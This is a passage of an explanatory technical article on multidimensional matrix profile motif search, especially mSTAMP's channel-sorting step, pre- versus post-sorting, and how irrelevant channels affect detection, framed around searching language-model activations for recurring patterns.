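# Multidimensional matrix profile methods for finding motifs in neural network activations

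## What is a motif, and how can activations be searched for one?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the pressure in a boiler once a minute. A motif is a stretch of a time series that recurs in nearly the same form. Analysts search for motifs in long, unlabeled recordings because a recurring shape is a reasonable first guess at something the underlying process does repeatedly. Yeh (2018), in *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool*, gives the example of a death metal song, where the motif is the chorus. The opposite of a motif is a discord, the stretch that least resembles anything else in the series. In the song, the intro and the guitar solo are discords.

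A language model produces a similar recording whenever it processes a text. At every token (a word or word fragment), each layer of the network holds thousands of numbers, called its activations. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn what a network computes, and a recurring pattern that spans several tokens might reflect a computation that the network performs more than once. Any claim that motif search can find such patterns is mostly extrapolation so far, because the evidence for the method comes largely from sensors, motion capture and audio, with at most a few hundred parallel series.

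### From a text to a table

Current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the processing as a sequence of additions. The model first looks up a vector of d numbers for each token. In every layer, an attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds its result to the current vector. A feed-forward block then computes its own result from that vector alone and adds it as well. The running totals, one vector per token, are called the residual stream.

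The residual-stream vectors after a given layer can be stacked in token order to form a table with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate. Each column is an ordinary time series that gives the value of one coordinate at each successive token. Together, the d parallel series form what Yeh defines as a multidimensional time series. Each series is a channel, though many papers call it a dimension.

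The tables are wide. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the sizes of many open models, and several of those with seven to nine billion parameters have d = 4,096. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has eight billion parameters and 32 layers, each with a width of 4,096.

Neuron activations can serve as a second set of columns. A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. The block multiplies the residual-stream vector by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The neuron activations are the values just after the nonlinear function. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 14,336 neurons per layer, or 458,752 in all. The layer counts and widths in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026)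 imply between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons in each of six larger models. Neurons also form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network treats differently from arbitrary directions.

A sparse feature is a direction in activation space that researchers learn from data, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *Priors in Time*). The dictionary typically has more entries than the vector has coordinates, and training penalises using many entries at once, so a typical feature is inactive on most tokens. The weights make a third table, with the same rows but one column per feature.

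Collecting activations takes little work. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) had each model write up to 512 tokens in answer to a prompt, then ran the prompt and answer through the model again in a single pass. It kept the final layer's vectors from the last prompt token onwards, as a matrix with one row per token. At 4,096 coordinates per vector and two bytes per coordinate, a million tokens from one layer fill about 8 gigabytes.

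### Comparing two windows

Motif search compares windows of m consecutive time steps, which in activations are m consecutive tokens. A channel of n steps contains n − m + 1 windows, one for each starting point. The analyst has to choose m. A window that is too short breaks an event into fragments, as Ranade (2026) points out in *Panache*, and one that is too long mixes the event with its surroundings.

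The standard measure of resemblance is z-normalised distance. Subtract from each window its own mean, divide by its own standard deviation, and take the Euclidean distance between the two results, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Berthold and Höppner (2016), in *On Clustering Time Series Using Euclidean Distance and Pearson Correlation*, show in a few lines that this is correlation in another form. Write x and y for the rescaled windows and D for the distance between them. Then

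D² = Σ(x − y)² = Σx² + Σy² − 2Σxy.

A window with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has Σx² = m, and the same holds for y. The last sum, Σxy, is m times the Pearson correlation r between the two windows. So

D² = 2m(1 − r).

Two windows of identical shape have r = 1 and distance 0. Unrelated shapes have r near 0 and a distance near √(2m). Mirror images have r = −1 and the largest possible distance, 2√m, which UC Riverside's *Matrix Profile Tutorial Part2* gives as 20 for m = 100. With m = 32, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 2.5, and a correlation of 0 to a distance of 8. Because the distance for a given correlation grows with m, r is easier to compare across studies.

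Rescaling discards level and amplitude, so two windows match perfectly whenever one equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. This is mostly a benefit for sensor data, and *QSMP* (Mendoza-Cardenas, Silva and Brockmeier, 2026) relies on it to cancel slow drift and differences in amplitude. The benefit is less clear for activations, because a neuron's value sets how much of its output vector enters the residual stream. A window in which the neuron barely moves can match one in which it swings widely, although the two have very different effects on the rest of the network.

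Flat windows cause a separate problem. A constant window has a standard deviation of zero, so dividing by it fails, and Ranade ignores such windows. Nearly flat windows are more troublesome because they can still be divided. Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues warn that a window with a mostly flat stretch, once rescaled, comes spuriously close to many other low-amplitude windows. Any channel that is inactive on most tokens will contain many windows of both kinds.

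### The matrix profile of one channel

A window's distance profile is the list of its distances to every window in the channel. The smallest entry identifies the window's nearest neighbour once trivial matches are excluded. These are the window itself, at distance zero, and the windows one or two steps away, which share nearly all its values. To avoid them, programs skip an exclusion zone around each window. Yeh sets the zone at m/2 steps on either side, while Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues use m/4, as does STUMPY's *The Matrix Profile*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library.

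Both settings still allow some overlapping windows to match. In a second tutorial, STUMPY's *Multidimensional Motif Discovery*, the closest pair of windows in a pure random walk channel overlap and are 1.1 apart. The windows of a genuine motif in another channel of the same data are no closer. Occurrences of a true motif do not overlap, and preventing all overlap requires an exclusion zone of m − 1 steps on either side of a window.

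The matrix profile lists, for each of the n − m + 1 windows, the distance to its nearest non-overlapping neighbour. The matrix profile index lists where that neighbour starts. The lowest value in the profile marks the best motif and appears at least twice, because the two windows in the closest pair are each other's nearest neighbours. The highest value marks the discord. A motif with exactly two occurrences is a pair motif, and one with several is a motif set.

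The first STUMPY tutorial introduces the idea with a series of 13 numbers: 0, 1, 3, 2, 9, 1, 14, 15, 1, 2, 2, 10, 7. The tutorial uses plain Euclidean distance, but the calculation below uses z-normalised distance, with m = 4 and only non-overlapping neighbours.

| Window starts at | Values | Nearest neighbour starts at | r | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2, 9 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
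| 3 | 3, 2, 9, 1 | 10 | 0.66 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2, 9, 1, 14 | 9 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 9, 1, 14, 15 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1, 14, 15, 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 14, 15, 1, 2 | 3 | −0.46 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 15, 1, 2, 2 | 3 | −0.11 | 2.98 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 2, 10 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 10, 7 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The last column is the matrix profile. Its minimum, 0.29, belongs to windows 2 and 9, which both stay low for three steps and then jump. (The correlation before rounding is 0.9898, which gives a distance of √(2 × 4 × (1 − 0.9898)) ≈ 0.29.) The discord is window 7, which starts high and drops. Its nearest available neighbour is negatively correlated with it and is 3.41 away, close to the maximum of 4.

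Windows 1 and 10 show the effect of rescaling. Both rise to a peak at the third step and then fall slightly, but their Euclidean distance before rescaling is 8.9 because one ranges from 0 to 3 and the other from 2 to 10. The exclusion zone also affects which windows match. Under STUMPY's default, which for m = 4 skips only one step on either side, window 4's nearest neighbour would be window 2, which shares two of its values, at a distance of 0.90 instead of 1.15.

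High correlations are also easy to get when windows are this short. In STUMPY's example series, which is only illustrative, six of the ten windows have a neighbour with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher.

Computing a matrix profile by brute force takes on the order of n²m steps. Yeh describes a faster algorithm, STOMP, which reuses work between neighbouring comparisons. When both windows slide forward by one step, their dot product loses one term and gains one, so the program can update it with one subtraction and one addition, whatever the window length. This reduces the total to the order of n² steps. For a year of minute-by-minute boiler pressure and week-long windows, Yeh gives times of 153.8 days for brute force and 1.2 hours for the faster algorithm on a desktop computer.

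### Tokens as time steps

A sensor usually samples at a fixed rate, but a language model advances one token at a time, and a token may be a long word or a comma. Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so a window of 32 tokens covers about 126 characters. If one of two similar passages contains an extra word, the tokens after it no longer line up with those in the other passage. Z-normalised distance does not correct for this shift because it compares values position by position.

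A token's position in the text also affects its activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) observe in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that the activations at the first position depend only on the first token, at every layer, because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens. If every text starts with the same marker, the first row of every table is therefore identical, which is a perfect but uninteresting repeat. Later rows depend on more context. Lubana and colleagues found that, in two pretrained models, the correlation between positions changes along the text, and the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activations. When the same phrase appears early and late in a document, context therefore contributes differently to its activations.

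Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that correlations along the text fade more slowly in deeper layers. Neither group searched for motifs, so the consequences for a matrix profile are inferred. One plausible consequence is that slowly changing channels produce smooth windows, which tend to resemble one another even when nothing has recurred.

Documents and contexts are also limited in length, so the analyst has to join many texts to build a long series. At each join, m − 1 windows contain the end of one document and the start of the next, and a match that involves such a window reflects the order of the files. Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues handle the same problem in recordings with gaps by disregarding every window that starts between s − m + 1 and s − 1, where s is the position at which a new segment begins. The same rule works for joined texts. SCAMP, a program that computes matrix profiles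 on ordinary processors and graphics cards, leaves out any window that contains a missing value, so placing one row of missing values between documents also excludes the windows that cross a join.

The share of windows that are usable depends on the length of the texts. A document of 500 tokens has 469 usable windows of length 32, one of 50 tokens has 19, and one of 30 tokens has none.

### Many channels at once

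When a motif occupies several channels at the same time, the search has to compare windows across channels jointly. Adding up the distances over all channels can hide a motif that occurs in only some of them. STUMPY's second tutorial demonstrates this with motion capture of a boxer who throws two punches. The right shoulder, elbow and hand move almost identically both times, but the left arm and the feet do not, and including their distances in the sum makes the match disappear. Channels in which the motif does not occur, like the left arm and feet here, are called irrelevant channels. Discords raise the same problem because an anomaly usually spans only a handful of channels, according to *Matrix Profile for Anomaly Detection on Multidimensional Time Series* (2024).

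Yeh's algorithm mSTAMP compares each pair of windows on their best-matching channels only, which suits motion-capture data from a boxer wearing a few dozen markers. In a table of activations, a pattern may involve a much smaller share of the channels, such as ten out of 4,096. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose those ten, so an algorithm can't try them all. It would need another way to find the pattern when nobody knows which channels carry it.

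## How does mSTAMP choose the channels of a motif?

mSTAMP replaces the search through subsets of channels with a sort. The algorithm comes from Yeh, Kavantzas and Keogh's *Matrix Profile VI* (2017). It measures the distance between two windows in each channel separately and puts the d distances in order. The best k channels for that pair of windows are the k channels with the smallest distances.

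mSTAMP makes this choice afresh for every pair of windows. It might seem simpler to pick promising channels in advance, for instance those that correlate with each other over the whole recording. Yeh and colleagues give a counterexample: two random walks with a motif planted in both at the same times. The correlation between the two full channels is −0.005. Among ten random walks with no motif at all, they would expect about 22 of the 45 pairs to have a higher correlation than that. A motif is a short local repeat and barely affects the statistics of a whole channel.

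### The steps

Write D_c(i, j) for the z-normalised distance between windows i and j in channel c. The k-channel distance A_k(i, j) is the smallest average distance that any k channels can give:

A_k(i, j) = min over all sets S of k channels of (1/k) Σ D_c(i, j), summed over the channels c in S.

The k-channel matrix profile P_k lists, for each window i, the smallest A_k(i, j) over all non-overlapping windows j. Its lowest value marks the k-channel motif. mSTAMP computes P_k for every k from 1 to d, taking one window i at a time:

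1. Compute the distance profile of window i in every channel. This gives a table with d rows, one per channel, and n − m + 1 columns, one per window j.
2. Sort each column from smallest to largest. A column holds the d distances between window i and one other window, so its first entry now belongs to the best-matching channel for that pair, its second entry to the next best, and so on. A row no longer corresponds to a fixed channel.
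3. Go down each column and replace the kth entry with the average of the first k. That average is A_k(i, j).
4. For each k, find the smallest entry in row k. This is P_k(i), and its column gives the position of the nearest neighbour.

The published pseudocode computes the last step as a running minimum, updated after each window. This gives the same result because the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i. The pseudocode omits the exclusion zone. STUMPY's source code sets all distances inside the zone to infinity before sorting, so they can never be the minimum.

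### Why sorting gives the exact answer

No set of k channels has a smaller sum of distances than the k channels with the smallest distances. Unless there are ties, any other set of k channels contains a channel whose distance is larger than that of some channel outside the set. Swapping the two lowers the sum, and repeated swaps end at the k smallest distances.

The swapping argument requires only that the score be a sum with a separate term for each channel. If the score penalised channels for duplicating one another, a channel's value would depend on which others were in the set, and sorting would no longer guarantee the best choice. Yeh and colleagues justify the step by the fact that distances are never negative, but the argument does not depend on this.

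Sorting the channels by distance takes far fewer comparisons than testing every subset of them. *MOMENTI* (Ceccarello, Monaco and Silvestri, 2025) gives the number for testing every subset as on the order of 2^d n² for d channels and n windows, one comparison for each subset and each pair of windows. With 38 channels, there are 8,436 sets of three and about 275 billion sets of any size, but one sort of the 38 distances gives the best set of every size. Even with 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, a sort takes only about 50,000 comparisons per pair of windows.

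mSTAMP compares each pair of windows on the k channels where the two are closest, so it always finds the pair and set of k channels with the smallest distance. The search is exact in this sense, although the closest pair may still be a coincidence.

mSTAMP averages distances, while other methods average their squares. *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* (Schäfer and Leser, 2024) adds up squared distances. Both approaches select the same channels for a single pair of windows, since squaring keeps the order, but they can rank different pairs as best. For example, distances of 0 and 3.0 have a lower average than 1.6 and 1.6 (1.5 against 1.6), but a higher sum of squares (9.0 against 5.1). Since D² = 2m(1 − r), ranking pairs by squared distance is the same as ranking them by average correlation. mSTAMP's ranking is slightly different and penalizes one poor channel among several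 good ones less.

### A worked example

Suppose a recording has three channels, A, B and C, and only two pairs of windows are close enough to matter. For pair 1, the distances are 1.0 in A, 5.0 in B and 2.0 in C. For pair 2, they are 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3. With windows of 32 steps, these correspond to correlations of 0.98, 0.61 and 0.94 for pair 1, and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.92 for pair 2.

| | Sorted distances | Average for k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
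|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1.0 (A), 2.0 (C), 5.0 (B) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| Pair 2 | 2.2 (A), 2.3 (C), 2.4 (B) | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| Motif | | Pair 1 | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |

Pair 1 matches closely in channels A and C but poorly in B, so it is the best motif on one or two channels, and pair 2 is the best on three.

For a given pair, each larger set of chosen channels contains the smaller ones. Pair 1 uses A, then A and C, then all three. But a motif with more channels may not contain the motif with fewer, because the winning pair can change as k grows. In this example, the two-channel and three-channel motifs occur at different places in the recording. Yeh and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best two-channel motif occurs at times 1 and 2 and the best three-channel motif at times 3 and 4.

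A program that found the best one-channel motif and then added channels to it would therefore stay with pair 1 and report a distance of 2.67 for k = 3, missing pair 2 at 2.30. Yeh and colleagues conclude that mSTAMP cannot save time by discarding candidates early (pruning) or by building large solutions out of small ones (dynamic programming). They call this unfortunate for speed but say it also allows the algorithm to find meaningful motifs among many channels.

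### Time and memory

mSTAMP compares roughly n² pairs of windows. For each pair it needs d distances, and STOMP supplies each one in a fixed number of operations. Sorting the d distances takes on the order of d log d operations. The total time is therefore O(n² d log d), for all values of k together. The paper on *tsmp* (2019), a matrix profile package for the R language, gives the same figure.

Memory grows only as O(dn) because the program never stores the full three-dimensional table of distances between all pairs of windows in all channels. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Yeh, 2026) explains that an implementation can compute the distances for one window at a time and update the profile as it goes. For 250 channels of 16,384 steps and windows of 256 steps, the full table would take about 520 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, while the distances for a single window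 take about 32 megabytes.

Yeh and colleagues measured running times on a server. With four channels, changing the window length between 100 and 900 steps did not significantly change the time. A year of minute-by-minute readings from four sensors, or 525,600 steps, would take about two hours of processor time. When they varied the number of channels, d, up to about 250, the time grew as d log d, as expected.

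The stated running time applies when the program processes the windows in order, a variant called mSTOMP in Yeh's 2018 thesis. If the program processes them in random order, each distance profile takes on the order of n log n operations instead of n, but the analyst can stop early with a usable approximation. In a test with three channels, the unfinished profiles already looked much like the exact ones after the program had processed 10% of the windows.

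An analyst who needs only one value of k can also avoid the full sort. *Matrix Profile for Anomaly Detection on Multidimensional Time Series* points to selection algorithms, which find the required entries of a list in time proportional to its length and so remove the log d factor.

### Guided, constrained and unconstrained search

Yeh and colleagues describe three kinds of search. In a guided search, the analyst supplies k and the algorithm finds the channels. Since mSTAMP has already computed every P_k, the analyst only has to select the one for that k.

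A constrained search also excludes or requires particular channels. To exclude a channel, the analyst deletes it before the search. To require one, the program puts that channel's distance at the top of every column and sorts only the distances below it. In the worked example, requiring channel B changes the averages for pair 1 to 5.00, 3.00 and 2.67, and those for pair 2 to 2.40, 2.30 and 2.30. Pair 2 then has the lower average for every k. When several channels are required, STUMPY's results are meaningful only if k is at least the number of required channels, because for a smaller k the average covers only some of them.

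John Criley, a physician at UCLA, helped develop these constraints and suggested examples from sleep recordings. A cardiologist looking for predictors of pulsus paradoxus, an abnormal fall in blood pressure during inhalation, might require the breathing channel and let mSTAMP choose the others. A neurosurgeon might exclude one of the two eye-movement channels, because the eyes usually move together, which tends to produce a strong but spurious two-channel motif.

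The second example shows a weakness in the sorting step. mSTAMP treats every channel as separate evidence, so two copies of one signal count as two matching channels. Two neurons in a language model that respond to nearly the same inputs could mislead the search in the same way as the two eyes.

In an unconstrained search, the analyst specifies neither the channels nor their number. mSTAMP returns one candidate motif for each number of channels k, and the analyst needs another rule to choose among them. Yeh and colleagues look for a sharp rise in distance as k grows, or use minimum description length, which favours the motif that compresses the data most. Simply picking the motif with the lowest distance would always favour k = 1, or leave it tied for lowest, because each average in a sorted column is at least as large as the one before it.

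The window length also affects which channels the search selects. Yeh and colleagues describe a distillation column with well over a hundred sensors. Rain from a short thunderstorm cools the column, which lowers the pressure and changes the flow rate. A search with one-hour windows might therefore find a motif in temperature, pressure and flow rate. With one-day windows, the search might instead find a monthly calibration run that affects many more channels.

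### Recovering the channels

The k-channel matrix profile and its index give the positions of the two windows but not the channels on which they match. Yeh and colleagues define an additional output that lists the k chosen channels for each window, though their pseudocode omits the steps that record them. Storing this list for every k would take on the order of d²n entries, far more than the profiles take.

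STUMPY identifies the channels afterwards. The analyst gives its `subspace` function the positions of the two windows and a value of k. The function measures the distance between the windows in each channel and returns the channels with the smallest distances. k starts at zero, so k = 1 returns two channels.

The function uses slightly different distances from the search. It first assigns each rescaled value to one of 256 levels, spaced so that normally distributed values would fill them equally. The levels are narrow near zero and wide at the extremes, which distorts the distances somewhat. When two channels match about equally well, the function may therefore return one that the search did not use. An analyst can find the exact set by recomputing the d z-normalised distances for the motif pair and sorting them, which takes very little time.

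The channels mSTAMP recovers apply to only one pair of windows. Ceccarello and colleagues note that the channels can differ from pair to pair, which causes problems when an analyst combines several occurrences into a motif set. Schäfer and Leser show three stretches of a boxing recording. The first and third share a punch, while the second shares only footsteps with each of the others. Each pair looks close on its own best channels, but no single movement occurs in all three.

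### Sorting before or after choosing the neighbour

mSTAMP sorts the channels before it looks for a window's nearest neighbour. A cheaper method reverses the order. It finds the nearest neighbour in each channel independently, which gives d ordinary matrix profiles, and then sorts the d values at each window. *Matrix Profile for Anomaly Detection on Multidimensional Time Series* calls the two methods pre-sorting and post-sorting. It attributes pre-sorting to the 2017 motif paper and post-sorting to a later method for detecting anomalies. Post-sorting needs one sort per window instead of one per pair of windows, so its total time is O(n² d).

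Post-sorting can average distances to different windows and so understate the distance to the best match. Suppose the two pairs in the worked example share a window W. In channels A, B and C, the distances from W to window X are 1.0, 5.0 and 2.0, and the distances from W to window Y are 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3. No other window is closer to W in any channel. The nearest neighbour of W is therefore X in A and C, but Y in B. Post-sorting averages 1.0, 2.4 and 2.0, which gives a three-channel distance of 1.8. The closest single window across all three channels is Y, at an average distance of 2.3.

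This error can hide a true motif. Suppose two windows elsewhere in the recording match at a distance of 2.0 in every channel. Pre-sorting correctly finds them as the best three-channel motif. Post-sorting ranks W above them because its distance is 1.8, even though W's matches lie in different places.

More generally, the post-sorted distance can never exceed the correct one, because each channel's nearest neighbour is chosen separately. The two methods agree for k = 1, since only one channel is involved. For larger k, the post-sorted distance can be small whenever each of k channels has a close match somewhere in the recording. A longer recording makes such matches more likely, so the problem should get worse as n grows. The difference matters for motifs such as a pattern in a language model's activations that involves many coordinates at the same tokens.

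The available measurements come from anomaly detection, where the program sorts the distances from largest to smallest and skips the averaging. *Matrix Profile for Anomaly Detection on Multidimensional Time Series* gives an example with three channels that normally rise and fall together, in which a stretch of one channel was replaced so that it no longer followed the other two. Only pre-sorting detected the change. Post-sorting missed it because it compares each channel with its own history and loses the relation between channels.

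Pre-sorting and post-sorting scored similarly across the paper's benchmark datasets, which have between 2 and 38 channels. On datasets without training data, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) averaged 0.757 for pre-sorting and 0.760 for post-sorting. On datasets with a normal recording for training, the averages were 0.717 and 0.682. Pre-sorting did better in both settings on the paper's other measure, which is based on precision and recall (0.324 against 0.275, and 0.252 against 0.240). These gaps are much smaller than the variation between datasets, which had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. Post-sorting may therefore be good enough for many anomalies, but these scores do not measure how often it returns a false motif.

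The 2017 pseudocode for mSTAMP uses pre-sorting, which Yeh's 2026 report describes as ranking the channels for each pair of windows before selecting a neighbour. Schäfer and Leser incorrectly write that mSTAMP computes nearest-neighbour distances in each channel separately and then sorts the channels by those distances, which is post-sorting. The mistake probably did not affect their experiments, because they ran mSTAMP with the STUMPY library, whose code also pre-sorts.

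### Three case studies

Yeh and colleagues applied mSTAMP to recordings of motion capture, music and household electricity. They had no list of correct channels for any of these recordings, so they judged each result by whether the channels mSTAMP chose made sense.

| Recording | d | k | Channels found | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 38 | 3 | Right upper arm, right forearm, left thigh | A cross (a straight punch with the rear hand) |
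| Song | 32 | 2 | Two lowest frequency bands | Drum pattern |
| Household electricity | 5 | 2 | Washing machine, tumble dryer | One machine runs after the other |

The boxing data came from a 40-second recording in Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture archive, with one channel for each of 38 joints. Using all the channels, the search paired an uppercut with a blocking and dodging movement. With k = 3, it paired a cross with the cross in a one-two combination, in which the boxer throws a jab first. An animation on the authors' supporting page shows the two punches side by side. The chosen arm channels are easy to explain, but the left thigh is less obvious, and the authors do not discuss whether it is part of the punch or just happened to move the same way both times.

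Schäfer and Leser provide a partial check with a boxing recording from the same archive. They used only the joints on the right side of the body and specified how many channels to select. mSTAMP chose mostly the collarbone, upper arm, forearm, wrist, hand, fingers and thumb, which broadly agrees with the selection made by their own algorithm. It found two of the ten punches, as expected, because it returns pairs. The test was easier than a search of the full body because leaving out the left side had already removed many channels unrelated to the punch.

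The music example was Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The sound was divided into 32 frequency bands, with a reading every 23 milliseconds and five-second windows. A search over all 32 channels found the chorus, which repeats in every band, and most of the other motifs with many channels were also parts of the chorus. For k = 1 and k = 2, the search found a repeated drum pattern in the two lowest bands, where percussion usually lies, while the other bands differed significantly. The right k therefore depends on whether the analyst wants the chorus or the drums, and using every channel is reasonable for finding the chorus.

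The electricity data covered a fridge-freezer, a freezer, a tumble dryer, a dishwasher and a washing machine in British homes from 19 April to 15 May 2014. It had 17,000 time steps, and the windows were four hours long. The distances of the candidate motifs suggested k = 2, and the two channels were the washing machine and the dryer, which people tend to use one after the other. The result is easy to interpret but hardly tests the algorithm's efficiency, because five channels have only 31 non-empty subsets, few enough to try them all.

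## Why do irrelevant channels hide a match, and how far does selection help?

In their 2017 paper, Yeh and colleagues showed the effect of irrelevant channels using an artificial recording. Every channel is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus a random amount. Two channels also contain a 30-step motif planted near steps 150 and 350, and the rest are irrelevant. With one irrelevant channel added, a search that averages the distances over all channels still found the motif, according to the paper's text. With eight added, it did about as well as chance over 100 trials.

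The first result is less certain than the second. In the paper's own plot of the three-channel recording, the best match over all three channels is at an effectively random position. A rerun of the same data in STUMPY also fails to find the motif.

In a second experiment, Yeh and colleagues tested selection by planting a motif in four channels, adding up to 256 random walks, and using minimum description length to choose k. Over 40 trials, mSTAMP's accuracy was still nearly perfect with 64 irrelevant channels for every relevant one, while the all-channel search failed in most cases. Ceccarello and colleagues later added up to 256 random walks to four real recordings and found the right motif in every run, though they supplied k in advance.

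### Averaging over every channel

These experiments use at most a few hundred channels, but a language model's residual stream has thousands. A rough calculation, which is not a published result about mSTAMP, can estimate what happens at that scale. It assumes that the irrelevant channels are independent white noise, in which every value is a fresh random draw. It ranks pairs of windows by average correlation, or equivalently by average squared distance.

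Take two unrelated windows of m steps. In any one channel, their correlation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so for m = 20 a chance correlation of 0.2 is ordinary. The sum of the correlations over d independent channels has a standard deviation of √(d/m). A search compares N ≈ n²/2 pairs of windows, and the largest of N normally distributed values lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The best chance pair therefore has a total correlation of about

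√(2 ln N) × √(d/m) = √(2d ln N / m).

A motif that occurs in s channels with correlation r has a total of about s·r, because the other channels contribute nothing on average. It beats the best chance pair only if

s·r > √(2d ln N / m).

The step from one pair to the best of many is based on Cai and Jiang (2011), *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, which derives the largest correlation to expect among many independent random vectors. In the notation used here, it is close to √(2 ln N / m) when ln N is much smaller than m. Cai and Jiang also proved that the correlations of any two pairs are independent, even if the pairs share a vector. Overlapping windows of a time series are not independent, but for white noise the overlap only slightly lowers the effective number of pairs.

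A recording with 4,096 channels and 10,000 steps has N = 50 million pairs of windows, so ln N is 17.7. With windows of 20 steps, the total correlation over all channels has a standard deviation of 14.3 for an unrelated pair. The highest total among 50 million such pairs is about 85, which is 5.95 standard deviations above zero. A motif with r = 0.9 would have to occur in about 95 channels to reach that total.

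A correlation of 0.9 is a strict requirement. If each occurrence is the same pattern plus independent noise, the correlation r is the pattern's share of the variance in the window, so at r = 0.9 noise accounts for only a tenth.

With 95 channels, the motif has roughly even odds of winning. The irrelevant channels add a random amount to the motif's total, typically about 14 in either direction. To win almost every time, the motif would need a total closer to 113, or about 126 channels at r = 0.9.

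mSTAMP's plain distances favour very close matches. At r = 0.9, the distance in a channel falls from 6.3 to 2.0, a drop of 68%. Small chance correlations reduce the distance by only half their own size, so a correlation of 0.1 takes off about 5%. On this scale, each motif channel counts for 1.37 instead of 0.9, and about 62 channels are enough. The advantage shrinks for weaker matches. At r = 0.5, the requirement is about 145 channels with plain distances and 170 with squared ones.

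The number of channels in which a motif must appear grows with √d, so the required share shrinks as recordings gain channels. With the same n, m and r, a motif must appear in about a quarter of the channels in a 32-channel recording and 2.3% of them in a 4,096-channel one. Plain averaging can therefore find a motif that appears in a large share of the channels, and an all-channel method did well in the LAMA benchmark for multichannel motif search.

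Longer recordings make little difference in white noise. Doubling the recording length n adds 1.4 to ln N and raises the required total by 4%. Longer windows matter more, because chance correlations shrink as 1/√m, where m is the window length. With m = 100, the required total falls from 85 to 38, which about 42 channels at r = 0.9 would reach.

### What selection gains and costs

Selecting the best-matching channels removes the irrelevant ones from a motif's score, but it also improves the score of every chance match. In 4,096 channels of white noise, two unrelated 20-step windows have an average correlation of about 0.65 on the ten channels where they are most alike. The best match among 50 million such pairs averages about 0.76, so a real ten-channel motif has to average a higher correlation than that to stand out.

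The general estimate comes from counting the candidates. Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k channels out of d. A search with selection compares N·C(d, k) combinations of places and channels, and the best chance combination has an average correlation of about

√(1 − e^(−x)), where x = 2 ln(N·C(d, k)) / (k·m).

When x is small, this is close to √x, which is the earlier estimate in another form. When x is large, √x exceeds 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The corrected form follows Cai and Jiang's result for when the logarithm of the number of vectors is comparable to their length. Extending it to an average over k channels is part of the approximation.

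Short windows need this correction. Cai and Jiang show that the correlation between two unrelated four-step windows is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

In the ten-channel case, the choice of place adds 17.7 to the logarithm and the choice of channels adds 68.1, for a total of 85.8. This gives x = 2 × 85.8 / 200 = 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.76. Being able to choose channels creates far more opportunities for a coincidental match than the length of the recording does.

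The table gives the correlation a motif needs in each of its channels, with d = 4,096 and n = 10,000. It assumes that the analyst sets k to the true number of channels.

| Channels in the motif | All channels, m = 20 | Selection, m = 20 | All channels, m = 100 | Selection, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 0.96 | impossible | 0.64 |
| 3 | impossible | 0.86 | impossible | 0.49 |
| 10 | impossible | 0.76 | impossible | 0.40 |
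| 30 | impossible | 0.69 | impossible | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Channel selection can find motifs that span only a few channels, which an all-channel search could never find, but when windows are short the copies must be very similar. For example, if the copies of a ten-channel motif correlate at r = 0.6, the search would miss the motif at window length m = 20 but find it easily at m = 100.

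For a motif in 300 channels, averaging over all channels works better than selecting some of them. Chance correlations are positive about as often as negative, so they largely cancel when the search uses every channel, but selection keeps only the positive ones. The formula exaggerates this effect for large k because it counts heavily overlapping sets of channels as separate candidates. A closer estimate for 300 channels and m = 20 is about 0.47 instead of 0.55. Allowing for this error, selection stops helping at roughly 120 to 160 channels.

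In *Detecting Subdimensional Motifs* (2007), Minnen, Isbell and colleagues tested channel selection on real data. They recorded six dumbbell exercises with a motion sensor on the wrist, which gave six channels, and then added channels of noise. Their algorithm decides separately for each match which channels are relevant. When they added one noise channel and increased its amplitude, the algorithm's accuracy stayed near 80%, while the accuracy of methods that use all channels fell quickly. Z-normalised distance avoids this particular problem because it ignores amplitude.

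Adding more noise channels reduced the accuracy of both approaches, but selection lost much less accuracy. Minnen and colleagues think their algorithm was finding chance patterns in the noise. This is likely because their rule accepts a channel as relevant if the two windows are closer there than in 80% of random comparisons, so an irrelevant channel passes about one time in five.

### Smooth signals and related channels

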